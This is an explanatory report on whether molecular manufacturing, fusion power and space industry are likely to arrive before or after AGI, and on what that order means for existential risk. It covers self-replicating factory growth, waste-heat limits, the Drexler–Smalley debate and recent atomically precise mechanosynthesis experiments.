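# Molecular Nanotechnology, Fusion Power and Space Capabilities Before or After Artificial General Intelligence: Likely Order and Consequences for Risk

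## The question and the terms it needs

The question is whether molecular manufacturing, fusion power or large-scale activity in space will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether that order would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. AGI means an AI system able to do roughly all the intellectual work that skilled people do. Engineers have proposed or pursued the three physical technologies for decades. Each would lift a limit on what people can make or how much energy they can use, while AGI would lift the limit on the supply of skilled thought.

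Even if all four technologies eventually arrive, their order matters because each one enters a world that the earlier ones have already changed. For example, Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, finds it very plausible that advanced nanoscale manufacturing, if it came first, would make computers cheaper and more powerful and so bring powerful AI sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a destructive molecular machine considerably easier to develop than an effective defence against it, and in *Existential Risks* (2002) he expected a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. Whether humanity enters that period with very capable AI already in use, and who controls that AI, depends on the order.

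Molecular manufacturing may also never come. Snodin guesses there is a 20 to 70 percent chance that an advanced civilisation could build it, regardless of cost.

### Molecular manufacturing and the other nanotechnology

Molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology or atomically precise manufacturing, means building large products by mechanically placing molecules with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler originated the idea and brought it to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986).

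Drexler began by contrasting two styles of technology. Chipping flint, casting bronze and etching silicon all handle atoms in bulk, and even a transistor of the 1980s held trillions of them. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules one by one. As evidence that this is possible, Drexler pointed to the ribosome, a programmable molecular machine that living cells have had for more than three billion years. It makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA.

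The ribosome carries the argument only part of the way, and Snodin's definitions show how far:

- Core atomically precise manufacturing is any system of nanoscale machines, themselves atomically precise, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products of the same precision. Ribosomes qualify.
- The complex version has stiff parts that work in a vacuum at many operations per second, and it feeds larger and larger assembly systems.
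- The consequential version is a complex system that makes a wide range of very high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and turns out its own weight in products within three days.

Neither the complex nor the consequential version has an example in nature, and only the consequential version would disrupt an economy. Drexler expects much more than Snodin's minimum. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition of his book, he describes a 10-kilogram factory that makes 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. He expects the main cost to be raw materials, at perhaps a dollar a kilogram.

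Most of what is now called nanotechnology is research on particles, coatings, fibres and transistors with features roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in size, rather than molecular nanotechnology. According to Drexler, many researchers were already studying such things in the 1980s and found that interest multiplied once they adopted the new word.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, use a four-level scale that covers both senses. Level 1 includes chemical synthesis, biotechnology and the patterning of very small structures on surfaces. At Level 2, large molecules assemble themselves with atomic precision, or instruments move matter with the same precision. Level 3 systems, modeled on living cells or on machines, can themselves build things. Level 4 is high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing, where Peterson and colleagues expect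 the more substantial risks. A claim that nanotechnology already exists can therefore be true of Level 1 without bearing on whether molecular nanotechnology will arrive before or after AGI.

### Fusion power and the ladder into space

Fusion power is electricity from reactions that join light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, into heavier ones. Today's nuclear power stations split heavy nuclei instead. Unlike molecular manufacturing, a fusion plant would sell something people already buy from other sources, electricity, so fusion's effect on the world would depend almost entirely on how many plants there are and how cheaply they run.

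"Space capabilities" is a broad term, so this report divides it into four levels. The lowest is cheap launch, followed by power and computing in orbit, then industry that uses material from the Moon or asteroids, and finally settlements that would survive if supplies from Earth stopped. A civilisation could reach the lower levels and stay there for a century.

The rungs also affect risk in different ways. Computing in orbit could contribute directly to AI development, while a lunar mine would do little for it in the short run. Only a self-sufficient settlement could survive if Earth became uninhabitable. Anyone who says that "space" will or should come before AGI therefore has to specify which rung they mean.

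### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of AGI may concern quite different machines. Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers sometimes blur the two terms. Peterson and colleagues, for instance, use AGI to mean AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks, reasoning that a system at the human level would probably soon surpass it.

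Snodin uses a third term, transformative AI, for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities, so a system could be transformative without being AGI. For example, AI might transform the economy by doing half of all skilled work very well, even if it did the rest badly. An AGI that stayed inside one laboratory, however, might not be transformative for a while because it might change nothing outside.

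Drexler has a more basic complaint about these terms. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he pointed out that people call a child intelligent because it can learn, and an expert intelligent because they can solve hard problems. Learning and competence are different, and talk of "an AGI" tends to merge them in a single agent. He expected AI to take over tasks piecemeal, including the tasks of AI research, until AI services covered nearly everything. If he is right, AGI will have no definite arrival date, and "before AGI" will mean before AI's widening range of skills crosses a line that the speaker has to draw.

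An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from Bostrom, who sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classes a disaster as existential when it is both global and terminal, and he includes futures in which human life continues but can never develop further. A ten-year Nazi-style Reich or a conventional world war would be horrible, but he classes them as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

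Bostrom also measured risk by the knowledge available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it could not rule the disaster out. The same standard suits the question of which technology will come first, because answering it means judging technologies that nobody has seen working.

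### What counts as arriving

"Arrives first" can refer to at least three events, which can be decades apart. A technology can be demonstrated in a laboratory, it can be used commercially for the first time, or it can reach build-out, meaning it has spread until it is large enough to change the world economy.

Whether molecular manufacturing comes before AGI depends on which milestone counts as its arrival. In 1989 researchers at IBM moved atoms with a scanning probe microscope, an instrument that works through an extremely fine tip. On a generous reading, that was the laboratory demonstration, and molecular manufacturing arrived long before AGI. If the milestone is instead a technology that roughly meets Snodin's conditions on cost and speed, Snodin's median estimate, assuming it is possible at all, is 2110, which is decades later than the usual forecasts for AGI. A build-out would come later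 still.

It is easy to bias the comparison by accident, by dating AGI from its first appearance in a laboratory and fusion from its share of the electricity supply. The gap between first demonstration and wide use probably differs between technologies. A company can copy software onto existing computers, as far as chips and electricity allow, whereas every fusion plant needs a site and a construction crew.

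The right meaning also depends on which consequence we are considering. One working specimen of a weapon that copies itself may be enough to pose a danger, without a market or large-scale production. Fusion could ease a shortage of electricity for AI only after many plants had been built.

### How the question took shape

*Engines of Creation* already covered most of this report's topics, though it has no chapter devoted to fusion. The middle part of the book includes a chapter on abundance through cheap production, one called "Thinking Machines" and another called "The World Beyond Earth". A later part, on dangers, opens with a chapter called "Engines of Destruction".

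The circle around Drexler had a practical interest in AI. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, estimated that making things in a molecular factory would cost tens of cents per kilogram, before legal and similar costs. Design would then be perhaps the largest expense, and the institute says this is why it has been interested in machine intelligence since its founding. It mainly wanted a machine that could do engineering, even if the machine lacked the full range of human thought.

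Drexler's 1986 account relied on "assemblers", tiny machines that could build more machines like themselves. He later dropped self-copying as needlessly complicated, and his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed desktop-sized factories instead. The self-copying machines remained in popular culture, along with the "gray goo" they would supposedly turn the world into.

The fear reached a wide public around 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to human survival. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The Register (2000) identified destructive self-replication as his main concern. A press report carried by IATP, a policy institute, quotes Joy as saying that these technologies were worse than the weapons of the twentieth century because individuals or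 small groups could cause the accidents and abuses.

Two years later Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden human extinction by rough probability. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone switches off. He ranked an accident with gray goo sixth because he thought careful engineering could prevent one. He was more worried about malice, since a molecular weapon would need no rare isotopes and no large factory that an inspector could spot. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. It supports the common memory that nanotechnology was once the leading worry, at least among the few people who drew up such lists, though Joy had listed robotics alongside it from the start. Fusion and space travel are not on Bostrom's list,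 and they matter to the question of order mainly because of what they would make possible.

Over the same years, molecular manufacturing lost its standing with the people who funded nanotechnology. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 with a budget in the billions, and Drexler writes that its organisers invited no one to speak about his idea and spent no money on it. By his account, they wanted to get rid of the nanobot stories and rejected the serious proposal along with them, which made the subject taboo in the United States for a decade. Drexler has a stake in the dispute, and his critics, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, held that the machines he proposed were impossible.

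Attention then moved to AI, even among nanotechnology's advocates. Peterson and colleagues, writing for the Foresight Institute, placed Level 4 nanotechnology decades in the future and called every other risk they examined more urgent. Drexler said in his 2018 talk that for years people could discuss nanotechnology in public but not advanced AI, and that this had since reversed. Snodin estimates that between zero and half of one full-time post went into nanotechnology strategy over roughly five years. This neglect is weak evidence about how dangerous nanotechnology is, since people can stop discussing a technology just because it seems far off.

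### Two separate questions

Which order is likely and which order is safer are separate questions. Forecasting the likely order depends on engineering, money and the threshold the forecaster chooses. Judging which order is safer requires comparing possible worlds, most of which will never exist. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both argued that humanity would do better to develop AI before molecular nanotechnology, but a person could accept every forecast that puts AGI first and still think that order is worse.

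The two questions are connected in one respect, because the arrival dates are not independent. Snodin gives advanced nanotechnology a 4 to 5 percent chance of arriving by 2040, but only 1 to 2 percent if transformative AI has not come first. Snodin calls these guesses very rough and unstable, but they imply that an early arrival of nanotechnology would most likely result from AI. The interval between AGI and molecular manufacturing would then matter as much as the order, because six months would leave far less time to prepare defences than fifty years.

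## How the three technologies would lift limits on manufacturing and energy

The speed of industrial expansion depends on how quickly producers can add equipment. This is slow today because machines come from other factories and need people to build, run and repair them. An economy that grows 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double its output. Molecular manufacturing would lift the limits set by labour and machine capacity, since a factory that assembles molecules from a design file could also make the parts for another factory. A shortage of energy would then limit growth. Fusion could relieve that shortage, but all used energy ends up as heat, so industry would eventually have to leave Earth to keep growing.

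### Factories that make factories

A molecular factory would have to be built up from smaller ones, because a single nanoscale machine is far too slow. Chris Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, calculated in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that one machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of material. His tabletop factory, which exists only as a design, therefore has about 10^17 fabricators working at once. Each makes a block 200 nanometres wide. Larger machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, and after 19 rounds the product is a cube about 10 centimetres across.

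Equipment that copies itself grows by repeated doubling. Let M0 be the starting mass and T the doubling time, which is the time a production system needs to make a second system with the same capacity. The mass after time t is then:

M(t) = M0 × 2^(t/T)

Suppose the starting mass M0 is 1 kilogram and the doubling time T is three days, the slowest pace that meets the standard for consequential manufacturing in Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*. After ten doublings, on day 30, the equipment would weigh about a tonne. It would weigh about 1,000 tonnes on day 60, about a million tonnes on day 90, and more than a billion tonnes on day 120, after 40 doublings.

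A factory can copy itself only if it can make all its own parts, so making its own weight in products is not enough. In 1992, Drexler published a design for a factory of about 1 kilogram that makes a kilogram of products an hour. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) says this factory could double in about an hour if it could make all its components.

Phoenix's cruder factory would make 4 kilograms in a three-hour cycle but would weigh about twice that. It would need three or four cycles to copy itself, and five or six to build a factory twice the size. Phoenix called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", since nobody had designed the fabricator in detail. Three days is therefore a slow doubling time compared with these designers' estimates, but none of them had a working machine to measure.

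### The energy cost of growth

If making a kilogram of equipment takes 100 megajoules, or about 28 kilowatt-hours, the fortieth doubling, which adds 550 million tonnes in three days, would need a steady 2 × 10^14 watts. Humanity now uses about a tenth of that, 2 × 10^13 watts, so a shortage of energy would stop the growth earlier. Demand would reach 1 percent of present human use at about the thirtieth doubling, when the equipment weighed around a million tonnes, and would exceed 100 percent during the thirty-seventh.

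If the factories could obtain only that 1 percent, their growth would stop being exponential. They could add about 2 tonnes a second, or 63 million tonnes a year. Growing the rest of the way to a billion tonnes would take sixteen years instead of one month.

The 100 MJ is an assumption, and nobody has measured it on a working machine. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, used the same figure to study how fast runaway self-copying robots could consume the living world. For Drexler's own numbers, Freitas and Merkle cite *Nanosystems*, where the range runs from about 0.1 MJ per kilogram for a nearly reversible process to about 100 MJ for chemical transformations. The example therefore sits at the top of Drexler's range, though other estimates are higher still:

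| Process | Energy per kilogram | Power for the fortieth doubling, compared with present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's nearly reversible mills | 0.1 MJ | 1 percent |
| *E. coli* bacteria growing on sugar | 48 MJ | 5 times |
| Assumption in the example | 100 MJ | 10 times |
| Phoenix's factory | 500 MJ | 50 times |
| Freitas and Merkle's first-generation assembler | 3,800 to 15,000 MJ | 400 to 1,600 times |

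Most of the spread comes from how much chemical bond energy the machine recovers. Freitas and Merkle put the bond energy at about 1.1 × 10^-18 joules for each carbon atom placed. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a machine that loses this energy as heat at every step uses about 56 MJ per kilogram before friction and computing. To get down to 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the machine would have to recover nearly all the bond energy, as a spring returns the work used to compress it. Phoenix thought that a very stiff mechanism might manage this, but that the energy is lost if the parts snap suddenly from one position to another.

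The figure chosen for energy per kilogram has little effect on the date of the shortage. With three-day doublings, a tenfold error moves the date by only ten days. The figure matters far more for how much equipment a fixed power supply can build, and at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, energy would not prevent production of the billion tonnes.

Faster factories would make the problem worse. Cutting the doubling time from three days to one hour would multiply the power demand by 72 if each kilogram took the same energy to make. It would probably take more, since driving the molecular arms a hundred times faster steeply increases their energy losses, as Freitas noted. Heat would also be a problem inside the factory. Phoenix's tabletop model would give off about 200 kilowatts while making its 4 kilograms, and he proposed cooling it with a fluid containing tiny capsules of ice.

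Energy could also cost more than raw materials, which Drexler, Freitas and Merkle expected to be the main cost. Freitas and Merkle put materials at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100 MJ of electricity costs $2.80 and Phoenix's 500 MJ costs about $14. Materials would be the main cost only if the machines recovered most of their energy or power became much cheaper.

Molecular manufacturing might supply some of that power itself. Phoenix estimated that a lightweight solar collector from his factory could generate as much energy in a few days as was used to make it. He assumed that a square mile of desert receives a little over 500 megawatts of sunlight on average and that collectors could convert half of it. On those figures, the fortieth doubling would need about 2 million square kilometres of desert, about the size of Saudi Arabia.

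### Fusion and the heat limit

Fusion would lift the limit on fuel. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Seawater contains an enormous amount of deuterium, and fusion plants would breed tritium from lithium. Unlike solar collectors, the plants would also run at night, and they would take up far less land.

The three technologies would not solve the problem of waste heat. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The physicist Tom Murphy describes the consequences in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math.

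Humans now use 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is small beside the warming from greenhouse gases. Using sixty times as much would release about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have put into the air since the industrial revolution. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so this heat would add 1 percent. Do the Math explains that radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the surface would have to warm by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7°C, to radiate the extra heat. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably more than double that warming.

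Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, arrived at a similar ceiling. He estimated that human technology could safely release at most about 10^15 watts of heat on Earth, fifty times present use, and called this estimate fairly liberal. Divided among 10 billion people, this is 100 kilowatts each, which he calculated would keep about 10 kilograms of nanoscale robots running continuously. Idle robots would not count toward this limit. He also thought that, to protect the environment, people might insist on a ceiling a hundred times lower, which humanity has already passed.

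How soon a sixtyfold increase would arrive depends entirely on the growth rate:

- At 2.3 percent a year, energy use grows sixtyfold in about 180 years.
- At 2.9 percent, which Murphy gives as the average for the United States since 1650, it takes a little over 140 years.
- If energy use doubled every year, it would take about six years.
- With three-day doublings, it would take 18 days.

No whole economy has ever doubled every year, and people who expect this usually do so because of self-copying factories or AGI. At ordinary growth rates, waste heat would not become a problem until the twenty-third century, so it is no reason to hold back fusion plants this century.

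Murphy extended the slow case in figures published by UC San Diego. If energy use grows tenfold each century, waste heat alone brings the surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. He meant this to show that past growth cannot continue, and people would certainly stop increasing their energy use long before then. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled Earth-like planets with exponentially growing energy use. They found that the heat damages the biosphere and eventually removes the liquid water, whether the energy comes from a star, nuclear reactions or fossil fuels.

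Solar collectors on the ground are a partial exception. The sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, so the collectors add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the land they cover. A fusion plant adds all the heat it produces, including the waste heat from generating electricity. On a crowded planet with very high energy use, fusion would therefore reach the heat limit before ground-based solar power did.

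Engineers could raise the limit a little. Freitas rejected sunshades in orbit because he thought they would ruin photosynthesis without reducing surface heat much. That seems too dismissive near the threshold, where blocking 1 percent of sunlight would offset the whole 2.4 watts and leave plants the other 99 percent. Removing the carbon dioxide that people have added would allow about as much additional heat, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, expected molecular manufacturing to make that removal much cheaper. But a 1 percent shade would allow only one more doubling of energy use, which takes about 30 years at 2.3 percent growth, and each later doubling would need twice as much additional shade as the one before.

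### Why the next step is space

Freitas concluded that in the long run only technological progress in space could avoid the heat limit. Earth intercepts about 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about two billion times as much, and nearly all of it passes into empty space.

Collectors in orbit would also receive more sunlight per square metre. Near Earth, sunlight delivers about 1,370 watts per square metre, with no weather and, in the right orbit, almost no night. The desert around Phoenix averages about 190 watts. The fortieth doubling would need about 290,000 square kilometres of collectors in orbit, a seventh of the area it would need on the ground.

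Generating power in space avoids the heat limit only if people also use it there. A satellite that beams power down to a city adds heat to Earth that would otherwise have missed it. So cheap launch and orbital power plants, the lower levels of space capability, would not be enough. Factories and computers would have to move to space too.

Equipment in space has no air or water to carry away its heat, so it must radiate it. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each face, so machinery producing a gigawatt of heat would need over a square kilometre of two-sided radiator panels. Each installation would have to be built with enough radiators for its own heat, but Earth's capacity to shed heat would no longer limit the total.

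Material would be the next constraint. Launching a billion tonnes of equipment would cost $100 trillion even at $100 a kilogram, which is far below present prices. That is close to the world's annual economic output, so space industry on that scale would have to use material from the Moon or asteroids. Bulk carbon on Earth would last longer. Freitas's inventory puts the world's coal at more than 10^16 kilograms, ten thousand times the mass in the example, but doubling every three days would use it up in about another forty days.

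Exponential growth would eventually reach limits in space too. At Murphy's rate of tenfold growth per century, energy use would match the Sun's entire output after about 1,300 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in 44 years.

### How the technologies depend on one another

Molecular manufacturing would help fusion and space technology far more than they would help it. Its main contribution to space technology would be stronger materials. Phoenix put diamond's tensile strength at 90 to 225 gigapascals, compared with less than 1 for aluminium and 1 to 6 for steel, and expected products to be at least ten times lighter for the same strength. Rockets and lunar mining machines would benefit greatly from this, and a small factory that could make most of its own parts would need fewer launches.

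Molecular manufacturing could leave little demand for fusion power by making solar power cheaper. Umbrello and Baum describe proposals to use it to make efficient solar cells at far lower cost, and to replace rare elements such as gallium and indium with common ones such as iron and sulphur. If such cells arrived before fusion power, fusion might still be useful where land is scarce or sunlight is weak. At Jupiter, for instance, sunlight is about 4 percent as strong as at Earth.

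Early fusion power would do little to bring molecular manufacturing closer, because nobody knows how to build the machines it requires. Cheap electricity would matter only later, once there were factories to run. Cheaper rockets and better solar panels can expand space industry somewhat without either of the other technologies, but fast growth away from Earth would depend on factories that make most of their own equipment.

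### What would still take time

Even with ample energy and room, the machines would break down. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that radiation has up to a 3 percent chance each year of damaging a cubic micron of small moving parts (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). At that rate, a block of these parts 5 microns wide, with no spares, has a 98 percent chance of failing within a year. He therefore gave every group of 8,192 active fabricators another 4,930 in reserve, which adds weight and slows the doubling. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* suggests that the equipment could last for months or years. Snodin is less sure, and lists poor reliability and expensive maintenance among the reasons the machines might work but never produce anything cheaply.

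Design would probably take longer than copying. A product could have more than a billion times as many parts as a present-day machine of the same volume, far too many for engineers to design one by one. Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, discussed compilers and the automatic generation of assembly procedures, and Phoenix relied on repeating a few simple parts. Phoenix calculated that a single assembler could grow into a full tabletop factory in about 40 days, but only if every design worked the first time. The process has some 57 steps, each producing a larger system than the last, and would take nearly five years if engineers spent a month debugging each one.

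Some of that debugging would require slow experiments. Phoenix pointed out that nobody knew how radiation would affect diamond-like nanomachinery. Fast copying would let researchers test more specimens at once, but they would still have to wait to see how a material ages over ten years or what a drug does to a patient.

Scarce elements could also slow growth. Freitas compared the composition of proposed nanomachines with that of living things and the Earth's crust, and found sulphur in the shortest supply. A robot that had to gather sulphur from its surroundings might take up to 41 times longer to copy itself. At that rate, the 120 days in the example, which assumes a three-day doubling time, would become more than thirteen years. A factory supplied with purchased feedstock would avoid much of the delay, and designers could choose other elements, so this limit is less strict than the one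 on heat.

Regulation is harder to quantify, and the advocates' cost estimates leave it out. The Foresight Institute expects the doubling time for capital to fall to days or less, and says the first nanofactory could quickly lead to one in every home, "given the proper legal environment". Governments would have good reason not to allow this, since a factory that can make almost anything could be used to make weapons.

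## Molecular manufacturing: whether it is possible and how far it has come

The growth rates in the last section all depend on a factory that nobody has built. Chemists and living cells already make molecules with every atom in its place. We don't know whether a machine could do the same by pressing parts together at a chosen spot, quickly and accurately enough to make objects large enough to see.

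### How the factory would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and collide at random, and chemists choose ingredients and conditions that favor the reaction they want. Drexler wants machines to bring the molecules together instead, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. A tool holds a reactive fragment by a chemical bond, presses it against the workpiece until a new bond forms, and pulls back. The fragment stays in place if the old bond breaks, but comes away with the tool if the new one breaks instead. The tool could also tear a piece out of the workpiece.

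Drexler's machines work in a vacuum, where no stray molecules can react with the tools. They also have to be very stiff, because heat makes every part shake. For an arm of stiffness k at absolute temperature T, the typical displacement σ is:

σ = √(k_B T / k)

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. An arm a hundred times softer wanders by 0.2 nanometres and could miss by a whole atom. Cooling an arm to 4 kelvin, or four degrees above absolute zero, reduces its wandering to about a ninth of what it is at room temperature.

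The rest of the design resembles a conventional factory. Computers control it, conveyors move parts, and larger and larger devices join small parts into bigger ones. Drexler expected the smallest tools to perform about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Small parts can work this fast because they move such short distances.

### What the ribosome proves

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* distinguishes three levels of molecular manufacturing. The ribosome shows that the lowest level, core manufacturing, is possible. It doesn't show that the other two are, because it works in water, has flexible parts and makes only proteins.

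Snodin thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that the complex level is possible. If it is, he gives the consequential level, with its limits of $1,000 a kilogram and three days, a 10 to 50 percent chance of being possible, or 5 to 25 percent overall. His figure of 20 to 70 percent is for a broader class that he calls advanced nanotechnology, which includes softer machines and methods that depend less on mechanical positioning. If such a technology existed in 2040, he thinks there is an 80 percent chance it would not look like Drexler's design.

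The speed requirement is the easiest to believe. Some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes, so molecular machinery can make its own weight in less than three days. But no organism can do this while making whatever a designer specifies out of diamond or silicon.

### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, raised two objections to molecular manufacturing in *Scientific American* in 2001. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). He argued that a reaction involves many atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit in the space. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to them and not come off.

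Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the two men's exchange of letters.

Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes need water and that living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley asked him to explain what it was, since chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

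Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that positioning the molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping them apart until they were supposed to meet. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another product.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He thought the reactions that would work reliably this way would make "a very, very short list".

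Smalley's "fingers" objection was weak, and he largely moved on from it. His objection that the list of reliable reactions is short is much stronger, because a factory that copies itself needs enough of them to make all its parts. Drexler's advice to choose another product works only while suitable products remain. Neither man could settle the matter by argument, because only experiments can establish how many reactions work reliably.

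### The 2006 review and the limits of calculation

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Congress ordered a study in its 2003 nanotechnology act, but the subject became "molecular self-assembly". Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes the trade group's Mark Modzelewski as saying that legitimate scientists had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

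The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published the resulting report, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The committee looked at Drexler's proposals anyway and did not declare them impossible. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiency that such systems might eventually achieve, and it recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, when the case for the design consisted almost entirely of calculations.

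Those calculations have been a poor guide to laboratory results. A group that included Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool easily pressed the pair onto the surface, but the pair tended to come off again when the tool pulled back. A version that held the pair with germanium atoms failed in four of five simulated attempts, and a version that used silicon failed in all of its attempts. Two such tools would also fuse if their tips met. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

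The two results differ because nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly for so many atoms, so chemists use approximations, which matter most when two outcomes have nearly the same energy. Some common methods also leave out the weak attraction between nearby surfaces unless the chemist adds a correction, and this attraction strongly affects tiny moving parts.

Theorists had spent years comparing tools for building on a diamond surface when Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham began trying it in the laboratory in 2008. Diamond turned out to be very hard to prepare and even harder to image. After ten months the researchers had only a few blurry pictures of the surface and could barely see whether a tool had worked, so they switched to silicon.

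### Placing atoms with a microscope

One route to molecular manufacturing, sometimes called the hard path, uses scanning probe microscopes. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap, and the same tip can push atoms around. In 2008, researchers used a related instrument, the atomic force microscope, to draw a pattern on a flat surface by swapping silicon and tin atoms with mechanical force alone, according to Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology*.

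A more practical technique uses electrons from the tip to knock hydrogen off a coated silicon surface. The experimenter then lets in a gas whose molecules stick only to the bare spots. Researchers have made single-atom transistors this way, and Zyvex, a Texas company founded to pursue Drexler's goal, sells equipment for removing the hydrogen. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the method places atoms precisely for only a few substances, including phosphorus and arsenic.

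The strongest recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on Somewhereville, the blog of one of the company's scientists. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers, and the Canadian government has paid for part of the work.

The end of the metal tip in these microscopes is usually an unknown jumble of atoms. The company solved this old problem by putting the workpiece on the probe, as *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes. The probe is a silicon pyramid, and its flat, clean top, tens of nanometres across, is the workpiece. Tall molecules on the opposite surface serve as both microscope tips and tools. Each is a small rigid cage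 with three legs and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine.

To place carbon, the operators work through the following steps:

1. They coat the workpiece with hydrogen, then use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chosen site.
2. They strip the iodine from one tool molecule with another voltage, which leaves its carbon pair ready to react.
3. They line up the tool with the site, turn the voltage off and bring the two surfaces together, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper at each attempt.
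4. After each attempt they take an image, and they stop when it changes.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this procedure to write an X with nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, and then made another chain beside it. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, where they both added carbon and removed silicon. The three papers report these success rates:

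| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
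| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove one silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

On bare silicon, pressing the tool against the surface placed the carbon only 54 percent of the time, and the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead, which is much the sort of trouble Smalley predicted. The same tool succeeded 93 percent of the time on a surface coated with hydrogen except at the chosen site. Drexler had said that designers could change the conditions when a reaction went wrong, and here that worked. Changing the tool worked too. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time and never left its carbon behind.

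Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 newsletter article, argues that this work begins to answer the long-standing question of whether reactions can be controlled mechanically outside the watery environment of enzymes. That seems right, since the reactions took place in a vacuum without enzymes. The work does less to challenge Smalley's short list, because the company has so far shown only a handful of reactions on one material.

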